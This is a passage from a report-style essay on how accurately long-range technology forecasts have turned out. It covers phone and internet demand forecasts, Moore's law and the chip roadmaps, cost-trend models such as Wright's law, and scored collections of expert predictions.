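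Schnaars and Wymbs gave more weight to cost in a 2004 paper, according to *Our love affair with the videophone*. They also blamed a weak economy and the lack of other users to call or any real need. The picture took about 300 times as much transmission capacity as the voice, and each set needed two extra pairs of wires with an amplifier every mile. In 1992 Noll still saw no widespread demand for video calls. Later events support Schnaars and Wymbs on cost, since video calls became part of daily life once ordinary phones and computers had cameras and an extra call cost almost nothing.

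Molnar was therefore partly right about what people would eventually do, but wrong by decades on the timing. Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, distinguishes one company's product from the class of similar services. A particular product is more likely to fail than the class, and a failed idea may return much later in another form, usually too late for a company that borrowed to build the first version.

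### The forecast of 900,000 mobile phones

AT&T made the opposite mistake about mobile phones. In the popular story, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T in the early 1980s that there would be only 900,000 mobile phones in the world by 2000, so AT&T left the market. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (So What?) gives this version and adds that McKinsey pointed to bulky handsets and poor batteries.

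There is better evidence that the number came from AT&T itself. *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, a company history, reports that in 1981 the cable television operator McCaw found a projection of 900,000 American subscribers in a document that AT&T had filed with the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Sisodia, a business professor writing in the mid-1990s, says the forecast came from Bell Labs and was for the year 2000. Both sources describe it as a forecast for the United States, not the world. McKinsey may have advised AT&T as well, but its role is poorly documented.

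The outcome is much clearer. American cellular service opened in October 1983 and reached a million subscribers in less than four years, according to RCR Wireless, so it passed AT&T's figure for 2000 about thirteen years early. It had more than 13 million subscribers after ten years and over 60 million after fifteen. The usual figure for 2000 is about 100 million, which fits that growth. Using that figure, the error ratio is 0.009, so the forecast was about 110 times too low. Over 19 years, that is a growth-rate error of about −25 percentage points a year.

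AT&T had no past mobile phone sales from which to project a trend. It could compare the mobile phone with car telephones or pagers, but these would have suggested a business tool for a small group of users. If the forecasters reasoned from the handsets of 1981, they assumed the product's early faults would last.

McCaw saw the same projection as an opportunity and entered the business. Its cable operations were then bringing in only about $5 million a year, and even 900,000 customers would have transformed the company, so a forecast far below the eventual market could still persuade it to invest. In 1994 AT&T bought McCaw for more than $11 billion.

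Forecasts improved once forecasters had sales to study. RCR Wireless' *60 Million Plus People Will Subscribe to Cellular by 2000, EMCI Predicts* reported a 1995 forecast by the consultancy EMCI of 80 million American mobile users by 2000, including users of newer digital services. The forecast was about 20 per cent too low, an error of −4.5 points a year over five years.

A short run of data could mislead forecasters. By Sisodia's figures, annual growth in American mobile subscribers fell to 32 per cent in 1992 and recovered to 46 per cent in 1993. A forecaster who took the 1992 slowdown for the start of saturation would have missed most of the market's later growth. ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, found that many mobile forecasts were hopelessly out of date after two years. It said forecasters struggled to model the change from analogue to digital networks, among other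 things.

### Australia's *Telecom 2000*

A few years before AT&T's filing, Australian planners forecast mobile phones and six other services in *Telecom 2000*, a report published in December 1975. Tony Newstead led the team of 18, which included engineers, economists, a psychologist and a journalist. They consulted widely in Australia, commissioned outside studies and exchanged ideas with telephone planners in ten other countries. *Australia's telecom 2000* (Newstead, 1977) summarises the work.

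The team gave a low and a high forecast for each service. In 2000, Newstead compared these forecasts with estimates for June of that year, about 24.5 years after publication.

| Service | Level in 1975 | Forecast for 2000 | Outturn | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 3.7 million | 8–10.8 million | 10.2 million | 0.78–1.06 |
| Mobile telephone | 7,000 | 80,000–800,000 | 7.5 million | 0.01–0.11 |
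| Fax | Within organisations only | 600,000–1.3 million | 1.2 million | 0.50–1.08 |
| Telex (typed messages) | 16,000 | 50,000–300,000 | Under 5,000 | Over 10 to over 60 |
| Data and internet | Within organisations only | 500,000–3 million | 4.8 million | 0.10–0.63 |
| Videophone | None | 9,000–200,000 | None | – |
| Cable television | None | 260,000–1.1 million | 1.2 million | 0.22–0.92 |

The outcome fell inside the forecast range for two of the seven services, telephones and fax, and just above it for cable television. The telephone forecast is impressive because the number of services nearly tripled, but it was also the easiest to make. About 60 per cent of Australian homes had a telephone in 1975, so the team knew that people wanted one and roughly how many homes were left to connect.

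Fax is a more surprising success, because in 1975 Australians used it only within organisations. The data forecast is harder to judge because few people outside research had heard of the internet in 1975, so somebody must have matched the old category to the new service afterwards. The ranges were also wide. The high forecast for mobile phones was ten times the low one, yet the actual number was more than nine times the high forecast.

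The Australian team consulted planners abroad but still made errors that those planners shared. It expected at least 9,000 videophones, even though AT&T had stopped promoting the Picturephone across the United States two years earlier. People who run telephone networks in different countries read the same journals and buy from the same manufacturers, so ten national opinions are far from independent of one another.

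Across all seven rows, the team forecast a total of 9.5 to 17.5 million connections, but there were about 24.9 million. Its forecast of annual growth was too low by 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points for the total and by 9 to 19 points for mobile. A planner who used the total to size the whole system would have been badly short of capacity. One who built separate equipment for each service would also have spent money on telex and videophone equipment that nobody used.

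### Internet traffic and the fibre boom

In April 1998, a US Department of Commerce report stated that total internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Odlyzko (2010), in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, notes that the report attributed the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest companies carrying traffic between networks.

The popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days implied growth of about 12.5-fold in a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T's laboratories, examined this and similar claims in *Internet growth*. He found that American traffic had roughly doubled each year since early 1997, counting any growth from 70 to 150 per cent as doubling. Most carriers kept their statistics secret, so much of his evidence was indirect. A joint study by the bank J. P. Morgan and McKinsey, based partly on his work, also put annual growth close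 to 100 per cent. Another consultancy, RHK, estimated 200 per cent, still far below the popular claim.

The table uses his estimates of traffic on the main American networks in December of each year. The last column starts from his range for 1997 and applies the popular claim.

| Year | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | If traffic had doubled every 100 days after 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | – |
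| 1996 | 1,500 | – |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 31,000–50,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 390,000–630,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 5–8 million |

After three years, a forecast based on the claim would have been about 240 times too high, a growth-rate error of more than 180 percentage points a year.

The claim had once been roughly true. Traffic grew more than 90-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996, doubling about every 112 days, while the World Wide Web was spreading and private companies were taking over from the government-funded network. People kept quoting that rate after growth had fallen back to about 100 per cent a year, the rate of the early 1990s.

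The claim's meaning also changed as people repeated it. Odlyzko reports that UUNET's executives were talking only about their own network, and mostly about its capacity, but the public took the claim to be about traffic on the whole internet. A company can add capacity much faster than its customers use it, and it can grow faster than the whole internet by taking customers from others.

Odlyzko showed that simple arithmetic could have exposed the mistake. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, it would have grown nearly 17 million-fold by the end of 2000. Divided among 500 million internet users, that traffic would have averaged about 1.5 million bits a second per person, day and night. Most users then had modems that sent at most 28,000 bits a second, and they connected for less than an hour a day.

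Influential people still repeated the claim. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the FCC, wrote that in 1999 data traffic had doubled every 90 days. In 2000 James Crowe, the head of Level 3, a company building fibre-optic networks, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fibre therefore could not meet demand for several years. His company stood to profit if investors believed him. The belief also encouraged high estimates of how much electricity the internet would need.

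Demand fell far short of the new capacity. New equipment added to the surplus by sending much more data through each strand of fibre. Odlyzko later estimated that companies had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and another $50 billion elsewhere, according to TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003). UUNET's parent company, WorldCom, filed for bankruptcy in 2002. The false growth rate cannot explain all of the unnecessary spending, since investors were also paying high prices for companies with no networks.

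Capacity grew faster than traffic on the Swiss academic network SWITCH's link to the United States, even though traffic grew fast. Between May 1996 and February 2001, traffic grew by 88 per cent a year, or about 20-fold in total, while capacity grew by 165 per cent a year, or about 100-fold. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of the badly congested link in December 1998, traffic grew only slightly faster for a short time. Later expansions had no clear effect on traffic growth.

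Odlyzko suggested that 100 per cent a year might be the natural growth rate of data traffic. He set no end date, so this was not a forecast for the 2020s, but extending the rate over 25 years shows whether it could have lasted. Doubling every year from 2000 to 2025 would multiply American traffic by 33 million. If the roughly 6 billion people who now use the internet shared that traffic, each would receive several hundred million bits a second around the clock, enough for dozens of high-definition films at once. Growth must therefore have slowed to well below a doubling a year. Odlyzko also used "doubling" to cover growth of 70 to 150 per cent a year, a range far too wide for a long forecast. After 25 years, the higher rate gives about 15,000 times as much traffic as the lower.

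Owners of undersea cables were still selling capacity under 25-year contracts. Odlyzko advised customers whose traffic doubled every year to spread the cost of such a contract over about three years. After three years they would need eight times as much capacity, and might find it easier to replace the original link than to keep it.

### Why the errors ran in both directions

AT&T overestimated the market for the Picturephone and, little more than a decade later, underestimated the market for mobile phones, each by a factor of more than 100. Excessive optimism about new technology therefore cannot explain both errors.

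The difference was partly in whom a customer could call. A Picturephone owner in Pittsburgh in 1971 could see at most 32 other people in the city. A mobile phone could reach any ordinary telephone from the day it went on sale, and the United States had more than 175 million telephone lines by 1980. Each new user of a service like these makes it more valuable to the others, which economists call a network effect. A new service may therefore never attract enough early users to get started unless it joins an existing network.

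Falling prices can have a similar effect. In the late 1970s, technical experts expected email to beat fax because it needed far fewer bits to send a page of text. But Elton explains that office staff could easily learn to use a fax machine, and that the machines had fewer problems with incompatible standards. More sales led to better and cheaper machines, which led to more sales. Email did eventually overtake fax, but a company that planned for it to win by 1985 would have lost money. When growth leads to more growth, a small error in forecasting the first few years can become a very large one after twenty.

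Regulators can also decide when growth starts. Bell Labs invented cellular technology in the 1940s, but Americans could not buy the service widely until the FCC issued licences in the 1980s. A forecaster who judged demand correctly in 1960 could still have predicted growth twenty years too early. Competition between licensed companies then helped lower prices, and prepaid phones later brought in customers who could not get or afford a contract.

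Common forecasting methods handle this uncertainty poorly. Elton observes that forecasters who compare a new service with earlier successes, or estimate how much households might spend on it, have already assumed that it will succeed, so their answer is at best an upper limit. If a service has a one in ten chance of attracting a million customers and otherwise attracts almost none, a forecast of a million will usually be far too high, and a forecast of the average, about 100,000, will be wrong either way. Stating both outcomes and their chances would be more useful.

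In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and revise their own. This method does not have to assume that a new service will succeed, but Elton doubts that it helps much, because specialists in a new service often have an interest in its growth. He also sees no value in asking potential customers whether they would buy something unfamiliar. Field trials can be more informative if they are large and last until the novelty wears off, but most of those he reviewed were too small or too short. Even the successful trials did not reliably lead to wider use.

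A network can succeed through new uses even if its builders misjudged its purpose. The Arpanet, the American research network that preceded the internet, was meant to be resilient and to use its lines efficiently. Odlyzko argues that the internet had still achieved neither aim by about 2000. The Arpanet's designers had not considered email necessary, yet it became the main use for two decades. Fibre laid during the boom could likewise carry services that nobody had planned for. But Odlyzko estimates that most new services take about ten years to spread widely, and a company with large debts may fail long before then. If traffic doubled every year, a network sized for the false forecast for 2000 would have needed nearly eight more years to fill.

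Forecasters who misjudge which service will win can also misjudge total traffic. Odlyzko put the growth of ordinary voice traffic at about 10 per cent a year, against 100 per cent for the internet. If a network carries 99 units of voice traffic and one unit of internet traffic, its total is growing by 10.9 per cent a year, and a planner who extends that rate expects 281 units after ten years. But if each part keeps growing at its own rate, voice reaches 257 units and the internet 1,024, for a total of 1,281. Energy forecasters who underestimated solar power could still get total energy use nearly right because solar's share stayed small. For a telephone company planning its cables in the 1990s, however, internet traffic was the most important part to forecast correctly, even though it was the smallest.

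## Tests of trend extrapolation on computing power and technology costs

Case histories cover only published forecasts, but a backtest makes new forecasts from old data. The researcher picks a past year, say 1980, sets aside all later data, fits a rule to the rest, and forecasts 1981, 1982 and so on. She then measures the errors against the later data, moves the starting year forward and repeats the process. If each forecast uses the six most recent prices available at its starting year, a series of 38 annual prices yields 528 forecasts, but these overlap, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

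Computing suits trend extrapolation because researchers have nearly four decades of annual prices for transistors and memory chips, and those prices fell so fast that the trend is easy to distinguish from the noise.

### Moore's forecast and its revision

An integrated circuit is a piece of silicon that holds many transistors and other components. Adding components lowers the cost of each one, until defects ruin so many chips that the cost rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore (1965), who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that this number had roughly doubled every year. He expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years and to reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his trend line through only five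 data points, from 1959 to 1964.

Ten years later he had moved to Intel, which he co-founded. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that complexity had indeed doubled about every year. He then split the growth since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, finer lines had packed components 32 times more densely, and cleverer design had contributed a factor of about 100:

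20 × 32 × 100 = 64,000.

Moore expected larger chips and finer lines to keep contributing at the old rate. Those two factors alone give 640-fold growth in 16 years, a doubling every 1.7 years. But designers had already removed most of the wasted space on chips, and he thought cleverer design could add at most another factor of four. So he suggested that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

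Moore's two-year rule has roughly held for half a century. *Looking to the Future*, an article on the chip industry's later plans, gives 15 billion transistors for an Nvidia processor of 2016. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, on sale in 2025, has 104 billion on each of its two pieces of silicon. Growth from 65,000 in 1975 to 104 billion in 2025 is a doubling every 2.4 years. Moore made no forecast for 2025, but extending his two-year rule that far gives 2.2 trillion, which is 21 times too many, an error of 6 percentage points a year. Extending his one-year rule of 1965 to 2025 gives a number about 700 million times too high.

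"Moore's law" also refers to more than one claim. In 1965 Moore counted the components on the cheapest kind of chip, and in 1975 those on the most complex. The chip industry's 2001 plan defines the law as a doubling every 18 months. Over 25 years, doubling every 12, 18 or 24 months multiplies the count by 34 million, 100,000 or 6,000, so anyone testing the law has to choose a version first.

In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec extended past trends in computing power per dollar and predicted that cheap machines in the 2020s would run about 100 trillion instructions a second, the speed he estimated was needed to match a human brain. In 2025 Nvidia sold a graphics card for about $2,000, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, that performs about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. By that measure, Moravec's forecast was right more than 25 years ahead. But the card reaches this speed only on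 work it can split into thousands of parallel pieces, and an ordinary processor at the same price is far slower.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Manufacturers turned to parallel processing because they could no longer make a single processor run much faster. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose quickly until about 2000, partly because smaller transistors switch faster and partly because designers divided the work into smaller steps.

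The semiconductor industry set out its expectations in roadmaps, shared plans that looked 15 years ahead. American companies began them in 1992, and companies from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998. Andrew Kahng, an engineer who worked on the roadmaps for more than 17 years, writes in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* that designers had shortened each processing step about as far as they could by 2001. The roadmap therefore cut the expected growth in clock speed to 17 per cent a year, the rate at which transistors were speeding up.

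Slides by Kahng (2002) reproduce the projections from that 2001 edition. The table compares them with 4 gigahertz (4 billion steps a second), a typical speed for a fast desktop processor in the 2010s.

| Target year | Horizon (years) | Projected clock speed (gigahertz) | Error ratio | Growth-rate error (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 9 | 11.5 | 2.9 | +11.7 |
| 2013 | 12 | 19.3 | 4.8 | +13.1 |
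| 2016 | 15 | 28.8 | 7.2 | +13.1 |

The cause was heat. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), times the square of the voltage, times the clock speed. For decades each new generation of chips shrank both lengths and voltages to about 0.7 of their previous values, which cut capacitance in the same proportion and let the clock run 1/0.7 times as fast. Power per transistor therefore changed by a factor of

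0.7 × 0.7² × (1 ÷ 0.7) = 0.49.

Each transistor used half as much power and twice as many fitted into the same area, so the heat per square millimetre stayed the same. Moore had relied on this in 1965, when he wrote that smaller circuits could run faster at the same power per unit area.

But a transistor designed for a very low voltage never switches off completely, so current leaks through it. By about 2005 manufacturers could hardly lower the voltage any further. With the voltage fixed, the calculation becomes 0.7 × 1 × (1 ÷ 0.7) = 1, so each new generation would have given off twice as much heat from the same area. According to a later roadmap report quoted in the trade magazine Dataweek, manufacturers had to either slow the clock or use fewer transistors. They kept the transistors, held clock speeds at a few gigahertz, and put several processors on each chip.

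*Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online comparison of successive editions, finds that the roadmap's writers added the power limit to their reasons for slower clock growth only in 2007. That year they accepted a ceiling of 130 watts per chip and lowered the growth rate to 8 per cent, and a later revision pointed to 4 per cent. The 8 per cent figure was partly a target. Kahng writes that clock speeds were already visibly flattening in 2007, but the group felt that forecasting zero growth would stall innovation in other parts of the industry.

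ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) had warned readers against this confusion. It marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet in manufacturing, and called it "a serious mistake" to treat every number as certain to come true. Some readers did so anyway. In a 2005 book, the futurist Ray Kurzweil printed a chart of rising clock speeds whose figures for 2001 to 2016 all came from the roadmap, according to its source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic Plot*.

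### Roadmaps that may have fulfilled themselves

Moore's law may have held partly because the industry planned around it. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals, design software and testing machines from many companies at once. With a shared timetable, each supplier knows when to be ready, and being late is costly. The ITRS roadmap aims to identify what the industry must develop "to continue to stay on Moore's Law", and it steered joint research towards the technologies still missing. A summary printed with a 2006 reprint of Moore's 1965 article calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. If that is right, the law's accuracy owes less to foresight than it seems to.

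Coordination cannot be the whole explanation. Transistor counts had grown steadily for three decades before the first roadmap, although companies may already have been aiming at Moore's published rate. The roadmaps also missed in both directions. According to *Looking to the Future*, the first American roadmap, published in 1993, expected chips with 100-nanometre features in 2007, when manufacturers were already making what they called 65-nanometre chips. Clock speeds fell far short of the roadmaps' forecasts, even though the same companies coordinated in the same way. Coordination therefore seems to have helped only where physics left room for progress.

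Steady trends also appear in industries with no such plan. The databases that researchers use for backtests include beer, aluminium and dozens of industrial chemicals.

### A formula for the error of a trend

Moore's law has a general form that applies to any product: its cost, after inflation, falls by a steady percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned this into a model that also predicts how wrong it will be:

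log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock.

The drift is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shocks have a standard deviation of s, and their effects last. If a shortage of silicon makes solar panels 10 per cent more expensive than expected this year, the model starts next year's forecast from the higher price. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift.

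To make a forecast, one averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, and extends it h years from the latest cost. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate over the h years, which adds s² × h to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, typically by s ÷ √m a year, and repeating that mistake for h years adds s² × h²/m. Together:

error variance = s² × (h + h²/m).

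Suppose yearly shocks are about 10 per cent (s = 0.1), and the forecaster has 20 yearly changes and looks 25 years ahead. Then

0.1² × (25 + 625 ÷ 20) = 0.01 × 56.25 = 0.5625.

The square root, 0.75, is the standard error of the log cost. Since e^0.75 is about 2.1, the actual cost has roughly a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 2.1 of the forecast. This is equivalent to a standard error of 3 percentage points in the annual growth rate.

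In practice, a price rise in one year tends to continue into the next. Without a correction for this, the formula predicted squared errors about half as large as Farmer and Lafond observed. Their corrected formula widens the range in the example to a factor of 2.8, or about 4 percentage points a year.

| Horizon (years) | Factor either way, simple formula | Factor either way, corrected | Share of simple variance due to the estimated drift |
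|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 33% |
| 25 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 56% |

Most of the uncertainty in short-range forecasts comes from new shocks, but at 25 years more than half comes from not knowing the true trend. A longer record therefore helps most with the longest forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, using only six years of data each time to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. Across 6,391 forecasts, errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. The overall size of the errors is a weaker test, because the researchers chose the strength of the correction to match that size. Beyond 11 years, costs also tended to fall more slowly than forecast, though few series were long enough to show this. Nobody has tested the formula in this way at 25 years.

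Computing costs fell quickly but unevenly. Yearly shocks to cost had a standard deviation of 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for memory chips. With about 37 years of data, the simple formula gives a 25-year forecast range of a factor of 4.7 in either direction for transistors and 12 for memory. The range for transistors is still small compared with the trend, which amounts to a 270,000-fold drop in cost over 25 years. Farmer and Lafond found that, in general, the faster a technology improved, the more its progress varied from year to year.

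One of their real forecasts can now be checked. Solar panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013. If the price kept falling by about 10 per cent a year, it would reach 30 cents in 2023, or about 33 cents in 2020 money. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the typical price in 2023 at 26 cents in 2020 money. The forecast was almost 30 per cent too high after ten years, well within its stated range.

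### Time trends and experience curves

Under a time trend, costs fall as the years pass, regardless of how much is produced. Under an experience curve, also called Wright's law after the engineer who described it for aircraft in 1936, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The difference matters to a government considering whether to subsidise a new technology. It can simply wait for the price to drop if the time trend is right, but under Wright's law the price drops only if somebody buys the expensive early models first.

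Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, backtested Wright's law, the time trend and four other rules on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with the time trend close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts had large, erratic errors because, with so few years of data, the extra term had mostly captured noise.

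The two rules perform alike because production usually grows at a steady percentage rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives figures for solar panels over 41 years. Costs fell at a continuous rate of about 12 per cent a year while cumulative production grew at 32 per cent, doubling every 2.2 years. Both a steady fall over time and a 23 per cent fall with every doubling of production describe this record. Forecasters can tell the rules apart only when production speeds up or slows down sharply.

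Lafond and colleagues found few such periods among their 51 technologies, and Wright's law did only slightly better than a simple time trend, though they cite an earlier study by Alberth that found Wright's law far superior. The surge in American arms production during the Second World War offered a better test, since governments ordered weapons for reasons unrelated to their cost. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, research on wartime production found that higher demand lowered costs, but Wright's law and a time trend still predicted about equally well.

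*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) used Wright's law to forecast costs, with error ranges, for solar power, wind power, batteries, and electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. Most later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell inside the 95 per cent ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate, but their ranges were wide enough to allow for this.

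The large energy models that inform climate policy did much worse. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year and none reached 6 per cent, but the actual fall was 15 per cent. After ten years, the average projected cost was nearly four times too high. Modellers had often used Wright's law but added minimum costs, and actual prices repeatedly fell below these minimums. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) notes that researchers have also compared rules such as Wright's law with experts' estimates for six energy technologies.

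The latest work again predicts a floor on the cost of wind power, but for a different reason. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of building wind farms into the turbine and everything else, such as installation and permits. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4 per cent a year, while the other costs have not fallen, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install. As turbines get cheaper, the other costs make up more of the total and the overall decline slows. For solar power, both parts have fallen by about 12 per cent a year. Extending these trends to 2050 gives electricity at $8 per megawatt-hour from solar and $43 from wind, with wind eventually levelling off at about $35. A single trend fitted to the total cost of wind power would not capture this slowdown, just as a single trend for telephone traffic did not capture the internet.

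The forecast for 2050 may also finally make it possible to tell the two rules apart. At recent growth rates, wind and solar would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Under Wright's law, costs would then fall more slowly too, and solar electricity would cost $12 to $15 in 2050 instead of $8. When Baumgärtner and Farmer withheld recent data, their forecasts were statistically consistent with it, but they concede that two short global series are too few to test the worldwide trends properly.

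### Missing technologies and missing quantities

Researchers choose technologies for these tests largely because data exist, and nobody has 20 years of prices for a failed product like the Picturephone. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024) lists biased selection of data among the common faults of technology forecasting.

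Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because they showed no clear improvement. These included crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. The researchers made this choice using each complete series, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. This may matter less than it seems, because Nagy and colleagues kept some of these products and found refined cane sugar among the easiest to forecast. But Way and colleagues point out that the costs of most technologies stay roughly constant, so a planner cannot assume that a new technology's costs will fall as those of the improving minority did.

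The dates of the data may be a more serious problem. Many of the series come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group and cover industrial chemicals, often made from oil or gas. These series stop just before the oil embargo that ruined the energy forecasts for 2000. Farmer and Lafond reply that their data do contain breaks in trend, but that these were too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. Chemical prices through 1985 would have been a harder test.

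Even a perfect cost forecast leaves out how much people will buy. Researchers usually backtest Wright's law using the production that actually followed, as Lafond and colleagues acknowledge. A forecaster in 2000 would have had to estimate how many solar panels the world would install, and the IEA's forecast for 2020 was far too low.

In Lafond and colleagues' data, cost and quantity are only loosely connected. The cost of wind turbines fell by about 4 per cent a year and that of geothermal electricity by about 5 per cent, but production of wind turbines grew by 40 per cent a year and that of geothermal electricity by 4 per cent. Over 25 years, those growth rates would multiply turbine production more than 4,000 times and geothermal production about three times. This loose connection also affects forecasts of the electricity that computers use, because people run more calculations as each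 one becomes cheaper.

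## Collections of expert predictions scored after the fact

Many long-range forecasts predict only that something will exist or happen by a certain year, so they contain no series of numbers to backtest. Researchers score such forecasts by gathering dozens or hundreds of dated predictions and having judges mark each one right or wrong. They then compare success rates by subject, forecasting method and horizon. This approach covers technologies that no statistical agency measures, but the results depend heavily on what the judges count as a success.

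### A hundred innovations for 2000

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had eight experts rate each prediction from 1 to 5 for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes the rating method. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant one that had not come true yet, and a 4 or 5 meant one the expert thought wrong or absurd. Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 passed.

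The scale mixes whether a prediction came true with how impressive it was. If five judges give a prediction a 1 and three give it a 3, the average is 1.75 and it passes. If seven judges give it a 2 and one gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and it fails, even though more judges thought it had come true. The total does not seem to depend much on this rule, though. Andy Hines, a futurist who had worked with Albright, later marked the same list alone and judged that 49 per cent of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 per cent had come close.

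Albright sorted the predictions into nine fields. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communications were correct, while no other field, including infrastructure and transport, did better than 50 per cent. One of the four worst-rated predictions was that engineers would use nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power generation. Kahn and Wiener also expected artificial moons to light large areas at night. Two of the four best-rated predictions were cheap, high-capacity communications links for homes and businesses, perhaps using satellites and "light pipes", and television broadcast from satellites straight to homes.

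Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their main list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the innovations to happen. He also points to their second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they gave odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83 per cent, so they must have thought the main list more likely than that. There is still some doubt about how confident they were, because the book contains a disclaimer that it does not try to predict the future. If Muehlhauser is right, they were badly overconfident. Untrained people who answer general knowledge questions with 90 per cent confidence are usually right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

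### Military technology for 2020

A later collection scored much higher. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 predictions about land warfare, most of them for 2020, from works published between 1991 and 2000. The sources ranged from a think-tank report to a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists each judged the predictions in their own areas, making 637 assessments in all. They scored predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

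The rule for success was generous. A prediction counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had built and tested such a system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. Kott and Perconti had also left out statements too vague to judge. But they made the test harder by removing the forecasters' caveats, so a claim that something might become available if research went well became a claim that it would be available.

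Predictions about information, such as sensors, computer attacks and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about physical things, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti calculated a probability of 0.4 to 3.5 per cent that a gap this large would arise by chance, depending on how they treated half-true predictions. This calculation treats the 81 predictions as independent, although one author, Michael O'Hanlon, contributed to 33 of them.

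Some predictions in the collection also contradict each other. For example, one author expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another expected none on ground or air platforms. A similar pair concerns laser weapons. At most one prediction in each pair can be true, and both pairs are in the physical group. Leaving out one failed prediction from each pair would raise that group's average from 0.65 to about 0.68, so the contradictions explain only a little of the gap.

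### Is information technology really more predictable?

In a third collection, Fye and colleagues (*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, 2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but they found nothing in their data to explain why.

Albright thinks the regularity is real. The costs of computing and communications were already falling steadily in 1967 while their capabilities grew, and Moore's law is the best-known example. When a technology improves quickly, even a forecaster who badly misjudges what it needs can get the date nearly right. Suppose a device will become practical when its parts cost a hundredth of today's price, but the forecaster thinks a thirtieth will be low enough. The mistake shifts the date by little more than two years if costs fall by 40 per cent a year, roughly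 the rate for transistors, but by about 40 years if they fall by 3 per cent a year.

But the questions about computers also seem to have been easier. "Pervasive business use of computers" was one of the four best-rated predictions on Kahn and Wiener's list, and large companies were already buying computers in 1967. Kott and Perconti scored a prediction, published by O'Hanlon in 2000, that armies would widely use computers on the battlefield. Predictions in other fields included human hibernation for months at a time and a light combat vehicle that an aircraft frame would carry, with its crew inside, for more than 1,500 kilometres. Nobody polled other experts on these questions when the predictions were made, so we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from differences in difficulty.

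Vague wording probably helped too. Judges can easily agree that a prediction of "inexpensive" communication has come true, because it includes no price. But vagueness cannot explain all of the success, since Albright's judges also largely agreed that a clear prediction, satellite broadcasting to homes, was correct.

Lenient judging would explain the gap only if the judges were more lenient towards one field than another. Kott and Perconti's rule may have had that effect, because a company can usually build and test a new program or sensor for much less than a new tank. An information system is therefore more likely to get far enough for the judges to count it as existing, even if no army ever buys it.

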